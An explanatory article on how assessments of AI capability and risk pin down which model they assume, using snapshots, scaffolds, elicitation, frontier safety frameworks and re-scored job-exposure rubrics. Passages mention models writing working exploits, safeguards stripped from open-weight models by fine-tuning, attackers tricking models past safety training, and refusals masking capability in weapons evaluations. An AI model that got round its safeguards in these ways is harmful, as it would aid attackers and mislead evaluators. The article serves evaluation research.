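# Specifying the assumed model in AI capability and risk assessments

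## Why every assessment assumes a particular AI model

An assessment of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, or of the harm it could cause, describes a particular AI system at a particular date. Analysts write such assessments to rate how exposed jobs are to automation, to estimate how much AI would help an attacker, or to argue that a product is safe enough to release. Other people then rely on them for months or years while developers release new systems. An assessment that was right about the system its author had in mind can therefore be wrong about the ones in use. The *assumed model* is the AI system that an assessment takes for granted, together with its tools, limits and conditions of use. Some authors name it exactly, but many write only "AI" or "current systems", so the reader has to guess which system they meant.

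### Models, snapshots and scores

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Its developer sets the function's numerical values by training it on data, so each further round of training produces, strictly speaking, a different model. The same product name can refer to different models over time. OpenAI offers *snapshots*, which are fixed versions with a date in the name, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, but it also offers general names that it can redirect from one model to another. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to gpt-5.6-sol. In 2023, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" was due to switch from a June snapshot to a November one on 11 December, according to the OpenAI forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023). A researcher who ran half an experiment before that switch and half after it would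 have tested two models under one name.

The same documentation listed a *context window* of 4,096 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and a token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The model could therefore work with roughly 3,000 words, including its own answer. Some models of 2026 have windows of 200,000 tokens, enough to hold a long book.

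Most serious uses also wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it write a full plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may account for part of the difference. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

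*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, scaffolds, extra training or computing time. Testers often fall short. In an October 2024 note, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

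A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and counts the successes. The score applies to one snapshot of the model, in one scaffold, with a certain amount of elicitation. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, treats its measurements as lower bounds for this reason.

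### Rubrics, threat assessments and safety cases

A *rubric* is a written set of scoring rules. A rubric for jobs might ask whether AI can halve the time each task in an occupation takes. A widely used job-exposure rubric from 2023 asks something close to this. To answer, scorers have to picture a particular system when they read the word "AI". If they picture a chatbot with a 3,000-word limit, they will say yes to drafting a reply to a customer and no to reviewing a 200-page contract. If they picture a system that reads the whole contract, searches the case law and checks its own draft, they will probably say yes to the contract too, even though the rubric's wording is the same.

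A *threat assessment* estimates how much a model would help someone, commonly a novice attacker, to cause harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's test for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Those 2021 tools are the *baseline*, the state of the world without the model, and the improvement over the baseline is the *uplift*. A threat assessment therefore assumes something about both the AI under test and everything else the attacker could use. METR also cites OpenAI's judgement that models like deep research, its research agent, were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help before the company added safeguards. A change to the safeguards, the tools or the model would require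 a new judgement.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its simplest form is an *inability argument*: this model cannot do X, so this use is safe enough. Anthropic made a determination along these lines in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a special written case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) once a model crossed a certain threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, give the threshold as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote in the same notice that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The finding explicitly names the model it assumes, and it gives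 no assurance about a more capable successor.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Many threat assessments and inability claims about the most capable models come from *frontier safety frameworks*, the published rules by which developers assess and limit severe risks from their own models. A typical framework defines *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. It also commits the developer to evaluating whether a model is near a threshold and sets out what happens if it is.

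METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. Some important developers are missing from that list, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged to publish a full framework.

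Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but some are now legally required to. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish one (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain a framework and send regulators each update (Zhu).

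Developers intend a framework to outlast any one model, so most thresholds describe abilities rather than name products. The company specifies a particular model when it tests that model against a threshold and decides how much effort to put into eliciting its capabilities. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, and nine set a timetable for evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that the frameworks are so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it met its commitments.

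### How the assumption fails

An assessment fails most obviously when a better model appears. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. If the Future of Life Institute is right to call this ability unprecedented, any assessment of AI-assisted hacking based on 2025 models needed redoing. Smaller improvements can also matter if a score was already close to a threshold. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) collects OpenAI's reported figures for the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, including a gain of 15.1 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Iacono warns that such comparisons mix changes in the model with changes in prompts and tools.

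People can also learn to get more from the same model. Starace cites earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with little elicitation, and 62.2% with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR's finding that on certain agent tasks the choice of elicitation made a much larger difference than the choice of model version. How general this is remains unclear. A large study of safety benchmarks, which Starace also cites, found that scaffolds had little effect once the format of the questions stayed the same. But in Starace's own experiment, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted beforehand that stronger models would need less elicitation. This kind of failure is easy to miss because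 a new model is announced under a new name, whereas a better scaffold may come from a hobbyist, and the snapshot's name stays the same as when the assessor tested it.

Finally, the world around the model can change. Suppose an assessor concludes that a model's written advice is of little use to a novice because the novice has no laboratory. That conclusion weakens if commercial laboratories that run experiments to order become cheap and stop checking their customers, even if the model stays the same. Changes can also lower the risk. A model able to exploit a software flaw becomes less dangerous once vendors have patched the flaw. Access to a model can change even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of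 Life Institute. Access was back on 1 July, according to Iacono's chronology. An assessment from that June that assumed public access to Fable 5 could have become wrong and then correct again within about a month.

### The pace of models and the life of reports

The snapshot gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 is dated 13 November 2025. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family less than eight months later, on 9 July 2026. Iacono also lists Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, and Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5, released on 16 July.

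Published research moves more slowly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and November 2026. The newest model each one tested was a median of 474 days old at publication. For 2026 alone, the median was 531 days, more than twice the time from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. The sample is broad but not exhaustive, and it leans towards medicine in the earlier years. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) used a different method and found a similar lag in medical studies, averaging about six quarters by mid-2026.

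Slow peer review explains only part of this. Where journals gave the dates, Gabashvili found that the median model was 299 days old when the manuscript reached the journal, and publication took a further 137 days. Preprints, which skip the journal, tested newer models, with a median age of 218 days. A successor does not make an old result false, as Gabashvili stresses, and it may not even do better on the task in question. But delay can prevent readers from repeating a test. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, 504 days after the date in its name, which is about the median age of the newest model in a journal article. If an article tested this snapshot and appeared after that median delay, it would come out in the week OpenAI withdraws the model, and readers could no longer repeat the test through OpenAI's service.

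Developers test their own models before release, so their findings are current at first, and they revise their rules more often than academics publish. The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted thirteen months, but the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, by Zhu's count. Microsoft, by contrast, used its February 2026 revision to change how often it reviews its framework, from every six months to at least every twelve.

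Old evidence would do less harm if readers could see how old it was. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation, and they estimate that about half of all abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind the best available at the time of testing on an index of overall capability. That is somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing. However, the figure relies partly on estimated test dates, and the median gap is only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state their dates. Iacono audited a much smaller, non-random sample of 40 recent studies and examined how they worded their claims. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which stays true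 when new models are released, with "Large language models achieve 68%", which is a claim about a changing population. Only seven of the 40 studies identified their model precisely enough for a reader to know which version produced the results.

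## Four ways to state the assumed model

Suppose an analyst wrote in 2023 that a rating "assumes GPT-4 with a short context". A reader today would struggle to tell which system that was, because OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-4 that year. The standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens, about 6,000 words. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues note in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) that OpenAI listed the short window among the model's limitations. By the end of the year, the company also offered GPT-4 Turbo, with a window of 128,000 tokens. The analyst's sentence also leaves out whether the model could search the web or run code, and who was using it.

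Authors can *pin* the assumed model, meaning state it explicitly in the text, in four main ways. They can name a model snapshot. They can list limits, such as the context window length, the tools the model may use and its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends). They can state a capability level, in the form "can do X for a person with skill Y". Or they can refer to the best system available on a stated date.

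| Form | What another assessor can repeat | What makes it out of date | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named snapshot | The test itself | The provider withdraws the model, or people move to a better one | Anyone with access to the snapshot |
| List of limits | The scoring of each task against the limits | A system in use exceeds one of the limits | Anyone who can read the product's documentation |
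| Capability level | The reasoning from the ability to its consequences | A system reaches the level | Testers with time, expertise and full access, often only the developer |
| Best system on a date | The search for the systems that existed then | Any stronger release after the date | Anyone with release records, for public models only |

A snapshot name is the most exact of the four, but it leaves some settings unspecified. Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. OpenAI set the default to "none" when it released GPT-5.1 to developers, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. The name "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" could therefore refer to the model answering at once or after long reasoning. A usable statement gives the snapshot, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and number of attempts.

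A list of limits states what the model cannot do. The 2023 job-exposure rubric, for example, capped the length of the input. Readers can then see which judgements depend on which limit. If a scorer ruled out reviewing a 200-page contract because of the context window, a larger window changes that score but not the others. The drawback is that individual limits go out of date quickly. Afridi and colleagues report that the context window of OpenAI's models grew about 500-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.1, from 2,048 tokens to 1,047,576. Limits also depend on each other. A knowledge cutoff, such as 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, means little without a statement of whether the model can look up later events on the web.

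A capability level describes the assumed model without naming a product, and most framework thresholds take this form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, the policy instead assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model can cross the policy's threshold for automated research by being able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five. These details matter because the same model can be useless to a novice and valuable to an expert, or able to do a job only at prohibitive expense. An assessment written this way holds until some system reaches the level.

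It is hard to determine whether a system has reached a given capability level. OpenAI ran three cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it released in November 2025, using capture-the-flag security puzzles, known flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), excelling at all three is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as "High" in cyber capability, partly because the puzzles follow scripted paths and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice the attack. OpenAI placed the model below High. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), such a decision rests on test scores together with "holistic judgment", so an outsider could not have settled the question from the scores alone.

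An author who refers to the best system on a given date doesn't have to choose a model, and readers can easily see how old the assumption is. Anthropic does something similar in its Risk Reports, which each cover the models it had publicly deployed on a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication. But "best" can be ambiguous even within one week. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 54.2% to 42.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, but trailed it by 76.2% to 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. According to figures Willison collected, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat both models on both tests a day later, but at first only users of OpenAI's Codex coding tool could get it. An author who uses this form should specify what the system is best at and who had access to it.

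### Hosted models that change or disappear

Most people reach the leading models through the developer's servers, and the developer can change what runs there. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, though GPT-3.5 improved at this task. The share of GPT-4's generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version tended to put extra quotation marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. A change in behaviour like this is not quite the same as losing an ability, but the distinction made no practical difference to anyone whose software relied on the March version.

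Developers can now choose dated snapshots, but consumer products still hide them. ChatGPT's "GPT-5.1 Auto" sends each question to whichever of two models seems to suit it, and outside developers cannot call Auto directly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1-Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the default in its Codex tool on launch day, so "tested in Codex with default settings" could mean either model that week. Afridi and colleagues observe that "the model" and "the deployed system" have become hard to separate.

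Of the four forms, only a snapshot name reliably reveals a silent change. A list of limits would have been the same before and after GPT-4 changed in June 2023, because both versions had the same context window. A claim about a capability level would have needed a new test. An author who relied on the best system on a date would have had to give the day of the test, because the model could have changed between the test and the month of publication.

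A snapshot name becomes a weak way to state the assumed model once the provider retires that model. In November 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT users that GPT-5 Pro, then about three months old, would remain available for another 90 days. Authors can reduce the problem by keeping the questions, the settings and the full answers, so that others can at least grade the old answers again. Limits and capability levels don't depend on one product, so readers can apply them to whatever replaces it. The problem is also much smaller for *open-weight* models, whose numerical values anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

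### The same model with more effort behind it

A snapshot can also become more capable in use without changing. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published techniques applied after a model's main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, it estimates how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and each applies to a particular benchmark.

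Recent figures depend heavily on the technique. In Starace's 2026 tests on the GAIA benchmark, the choice of scaffold made a difference of 14 or 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on how one counts the spoiled runs, and 6 points for GPT-5.5. More thinking time can make a much smaller difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76.5% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified at its "high" reasoning setting and 77.9% at "extra high", a difference of about seven problems. This comparison is cleaner than most because only the setting changed. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) instead compares the new model at "extra high" with the older GPT-5.1-Codex at "high", which scored 73.7%, so a third of the 4.2-point gain came from the setting.

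Mixed comparisons also produce much more striking numbers. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI attributes the gain partly to the newer model's ability to keep working on long tasks, but the two models were also trained differently. The two scores don't show how much of the gain GPT-5 would have made with a better scaffold.

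Safety training can hide ability from testers too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one of OpenAI's tests of biological risk, so that test gave no information about what the model knows. In another test, on practical laboratory know-how, it scored 77%, just under the 80% that experts reached by consensus. If OpenAI had counted refusals as correct, the same answers from the same snapshot would have scored above the experts.

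In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team was blunter than the company about the gaps in its 2024 evaluations. The commenter acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" but wrote that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds.

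An author who names a snapshot therefore also has to name the scaffold and the budget. An author who specifies the best system on a date has to do the same, since the best model in a poor scaffold may perform worse than a weaker model in a good one. A list of limits needs to include a cap on computing time or money per task. A capability level is least affected by these choices, because it describes the result however the user obtains it. But a finding that a model falls short of that level still depends on how hard the testers tried.

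Open-weight models are the extreme case, because outsiders can retrain them and strip out their safeguards. If Davidson and colleagues are right about the cost of retraining, many groups could afford it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) warns that a developer that releases a model's weights may find it "difficult or impossible" to pass the policy's tests of resistance to misuse, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. For these models, a snapshot name identifies only the starting point, which the author can specify exactly, for example with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The assessment should also say how much retraining it allows for, perhaps "this model and anything a team with $10,000 could make from it". A capability level can cover the retrained versions as well, provided the testers did some fine-tuning of their own.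 A list of limits probably won't account for them, since a retrained model can have the same context window and tools as the original but quite different skills.

### Context limits and compaction

A model's documented context limit has become a poor guide to the size of task it can handle, although a single number looks like the easiest assumption to state. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use *compaction*. When a Codex session approaches the limit of the context window, the system prunes the history, keeps the most important parts and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is complete. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task, and that it worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Some tasks it can now finish would previously have failed because the window ran out.

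Willison pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already summarized earlier parts of a session when the context ran out. OpenAI went further by training the model itself to do this. Since a scaffold can do a version of compaction, a developer could add it to an older model without changing the model's documented context window. An assessor who had assumed that this model could not take on a week-long project would find no reason in its specifications to revisit that assumption.

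The window still matters because it limits how much the model can consider at once, and pruning loses detail. That loss may matter little when a model repairs a program one file at a time. But a model checking whether clause 14 of a contract contradicts a footnote 300 pages later may no longer have the wording of both, unless it can reopen the document. An assumption about length should therefore state the size of the window, the total amount of material the model may work through in one task, and whether it can reread its sources. An assessment that names a snapshot should also say whether compaction was on, as OpenAI did for its launch scores. A capability level can leave out these details if it describes the whole task, such as "can find contradictions in a 500-page contract", rather than a number of tokens.

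### What the frameworks ask of testers

The frontier safety frameworks base elicitation on what somebody else could get out of the model, but they differ over who that is. Anthropic originally required 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 it dropped the figure, saying that specific methods go out of date, and required testers to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" instead. Under its more detailed 2025 policy, testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its safety training, and therefore to test versions without that training. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. In judging how far such techniques might still improve, Anthropic counted those available to a "moderately resourced group" without large custom infrastructure or confidential information.

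Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July mentions the 2024 rule only in its changelog. The company now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to report its evaluations, but it no longer specifies whose effort the testers must match. This leaves more to the judgement of whoever writes the Risk Report.

OpenAI's testers also imitate the attacker described in the company's threat model. They use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". These rules date from April 2025. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls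 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the assumed model is partly a forecast, because testers try to add enough scaffolding and computing time to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. Google accepts that other actors may put far more effort into elicitation than its testers do, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. There it also draws on its own experience of using models to speed up that research.

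A finding under any of these rules combines three forms of specification: a particular snapshot, a capability level, and the best test methods known on the date of the test. Developers don't always report all three. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and that, with "the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The phrase doesn't specify which tools. This omission does little harm in a positive finding, because one working combination is enough to call for stronger safeguards. It would make a negative finding nearly worthless, because readers could not tell whether the testers had tried the tools an attacker would use.

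### One assumption in four forms

The analyst from 2023 could have replaced "assumes GPT-4 with a short context" with any of these:

- Named snapshot: "We tested gpt-4-0613 through OpenAI's programming interface from 1 to 14 September 2023, with an 8,192-token window, no tools, one attempt per question and the prompts in the appendix."
- List of limits: "The model can handle 8,192 tokens in total, including its answer. It cannot search the web, run code, open files or carry a summary into a new session, and its training data end in September 2021."
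- Capability level: "From rough notes, the model can draft a two-page letter that an office worker with no technical training could send after ten minutes of corrections. It cannot reliably find contradictions between two 50-page contracts, even with a lawyer feeding it the text in pieces."
- Best system on a date: "We assume the language model with the highest score on the named benchmark among those any member of the public could pay to use on 1 September 2023, with the best scaffold published by then."

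The versions are not equivalent. The one that refers to the best system leaves out the short context window. OpenAI was offering some customers a GPT-4 with four times the window at the time, so which model the analyst meant depends on the words "any member of the public". The version that gives a capability level commits the analyst to a claim about contracts that was only suggested in the original sentence and would need separate evidence.

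The four forms also age differently. A reader in December 2026 can see at once that current models exceed every item in the list of limits, and can pick out the scores that depended on each limit. To use the capability level, the reader would have to give a current model the two contracts. The snapshot and the date need no revision, but they don't help the reader decide whether the conclusion still holds. An assessment that others will rely on for long therefore needs both a snapshot with its settings, to record what the assessor tested, and a capability level or a list of limits, to show which improvement would overturn the result.

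## A job-exposure rubric written for the models of 2023

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used the job-exposure rubric mentioned in earlier sections to estimate how much of the work in the United States could be done faster with the help of a language model. Researchers still use the scores in 2026, and several teams have *re-scored* the same kind of tasks. Re-scoring means applying an assessment again after the assumed model, or the rubric that describes it, has changed. The new scores differ from the old ones and from each other, and much of the difference is not due to progress in AI.

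### Four labels and one formula

The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The version the team used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations, such as an online merchant's task of confirming orders by email. Raters had to decide whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality. They gave each task one of four labels:

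- E0, no exposure: the model does not halve the time, or the quality falls. Tasks that need a lot of human contact also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, used through ChatGPT or a similar interface, halves the time.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone is not enough, but "it is easy to imagine" additional software, built on top of it, that would halve the time.
- E3, exposure through images: the worker would also need a system that can view, caption and create images.

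The analysis counts E3 as part of E2. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the study's three scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks (two E1, four E2 and four E0) scores 0.2 on α, 0.4 on β and 0.6 on ζ. Eloundou and colleagues use β unless they state otherwise. They give E2 tasks half weight in β because software built on the model needs further investment.

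On β, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in those with at least half exposed. The 19% depends heavily on the formula. By the human raters' labels, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed is 3% on α and as much as 49% on ζ. These figures describe technical potential, and the study makes no prediction about when firms will adopt the technology or whether jobs will disappear.

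People and an early version of GPT-4 both rated the tasks. They gave the same label about 66% of the time, and their average β for an occupation was similar, at 0.30 for people and 0.34 for GPT-4. They agreed on α 81% of the time, but each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, so assigning that label at random would have produced about 75% agreement.

### The model the raters had to imagine

Raters in the study were to consider "the most powerful OpenAI large language model" (Appendix A.1). The instructions described a model that could handle tasks with text input and output "where the context for the input can be captured in 2000 words" but that "cannot draw up-to-date facts (those from <1 year ago)" unless the user supplied them. In the previous section's terms, this specification combines an undated reference to the best available system with a list of limits.

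The two parts of that description no longer fit the same model, because OpenAI's most powerful model changes every few months while the stated limits are still those of 2023. A rater who reads the text today has to choose between the current model, which has neither limit, and an imaginary one with both.

Even in 2023, readers could not easily tell which model the rubric referred to. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to picture a model like those available through ChatGPT and OpenAI's Playground. At the time of labelling, those included the GPT-3.5 family but not GPT-4. Yet a footnote says that GPT-4's observed capabilities "strongly motivated" the team, and the hired annotators had already reviewed GPT-4's output in their work for OpenAI. GPT-4 was also a rater, so on a strict reading of the instructions it was judging what a weaker model could do.

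The limits determined whether a task was E1 or E2. The rubric's examples of E2 software include tools that summarize documents longer than 2,000 words, look up recent facts on the internet or search an organization's files. Summarizing a 40-page witness statement was therefore an E2 task in 2023 and counted for half a point. A standard chatbot can now do it without extra software, which would make it an E1 task and count for a full point.

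Lifting the limits therefore raises α most, raises β by half as much, and leaves ζ unchanged, because ζ already included full credit for software that someone could easily imagine. An E0 label changes only if AI learns to do something that raters in 2023 could not easily imagine, or if they misjudged the task. So ζ was partly a forecast, and it has probably stayed more accurate than α.

### How far the scores travelled

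Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced a sample of studies by academics, research organizations, AI companies and governments that used the 2023 scores between 2024 and 2026. One used them to choose which Danish occupations to follow in a study of chatbot adoption. Another used them as one of four measures in an analysis of pay, hours and employment in Britain. At least one 2026 study in the sample cites only two later papers that build on the original, not the original itself. Eloundou and colleagues had listed the limitations of their scores quite fully, but Lund and colleagues point out that later studies using the scores did not always mention those limitations.

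Lund and colleagues also tried to measure how much AI had improved in the meantime, using the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organization Epoch AI. By this measure, the best models of 2026 scored 26% higher than GPT-4.

The index solves a practical problem, which is that developers test different models on different benchmarks. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying statistical model, which places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

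expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all the values together from the available results, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

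The resulting scale is linear but has no natural zero, so percentage gaps between scores are meaningless. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. A 26% gap from GPT-4's score of 126 is about 33 points. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, GPT-4 would score 26, and the same 33 points would be a gap of about 126%.

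Thirty-three points is more than one and a half times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. If that relation held over the whole range, which is a large assumption, 33 points would mean six or seven doublings.

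Even this probably understates how far models have advanced beyond the one the rubric assumed, because Lund and colleagues start from GPT-4, while the rubric pointed raters towards GPT-3.5. The index also doesn't measure how many labels are out of date, since a gain of 33 points may change nearly every score for a paralegal and none for a roofer.

### Old labels inside new data

The 2023 assumption also survives in a newer measure called observed exposure, even though that measure combines theoretical capability with records of how people actually use Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced the measure in *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic report from March.

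*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi), a November 2026 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains the formula, which filters out tasks rated E0 in 2023. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related traffic and its 2023 β is at least 0.5. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far people hand the work over instead of asking for help with it. Since β for a single task is 0 for E0, 0.5 for E2 and 1 for E1, the β threshold removes all E0 tasks and no others.

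If the 2023 raters labelled a task E0, its observed exposure is zero even if Claude's users bring it up 50,000 times in 2026. There are reasons to filter tasks this way, since people may chat about a task without getting much help with it, and software may match conversations to the wrong task. But the filter also discards the observations that could show a 2023 label is out of date. Publishing the measure with and without the filter would be a simple remedy.

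Mouchel and colleagues use Anthropic's task scores to adjust their own exposure index, so a 2023 judgement about GPT-3.5-era AI slightly influences an index from November 2026. They disclose this and also publish an unadjusted version.

The filter also biases any comparison with usage in favor of the 2023 labels. Every task with a positive usage score is one that those labels counted as exposed, so they cannot miss any. Mouchel and colleagues avoid this by comparing only tasks that passed the filter. They pair a task that has recorded usage with one that doesn't, and measure how often a set of scores ranks the used task higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 2023 labels are right 54% of the time, and the four versions of the new index are right between 64% and 67% of the time.

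### The same text with newer raters

The easiest way to update the scores is to give the old rubric to a new model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, did this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 on identical tasks and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to the summary by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of the labels. The share of occupations at high risk was 3% with one model and 51% with another, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

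At least one of the three newer raters gave an average well below GPT-4's 0.34, provided the averages use the same β formula. If the newer raters differed from GPT-4 only in knowing more about what AI can do, all three averages should have moved in the same direction. The choice of rater also changed economic conclusions. In one analysis by Yin and colleagues, the estimated effect of AI exposure across US counties was negative and statistically significant with one rater, and positive but not significant with another.

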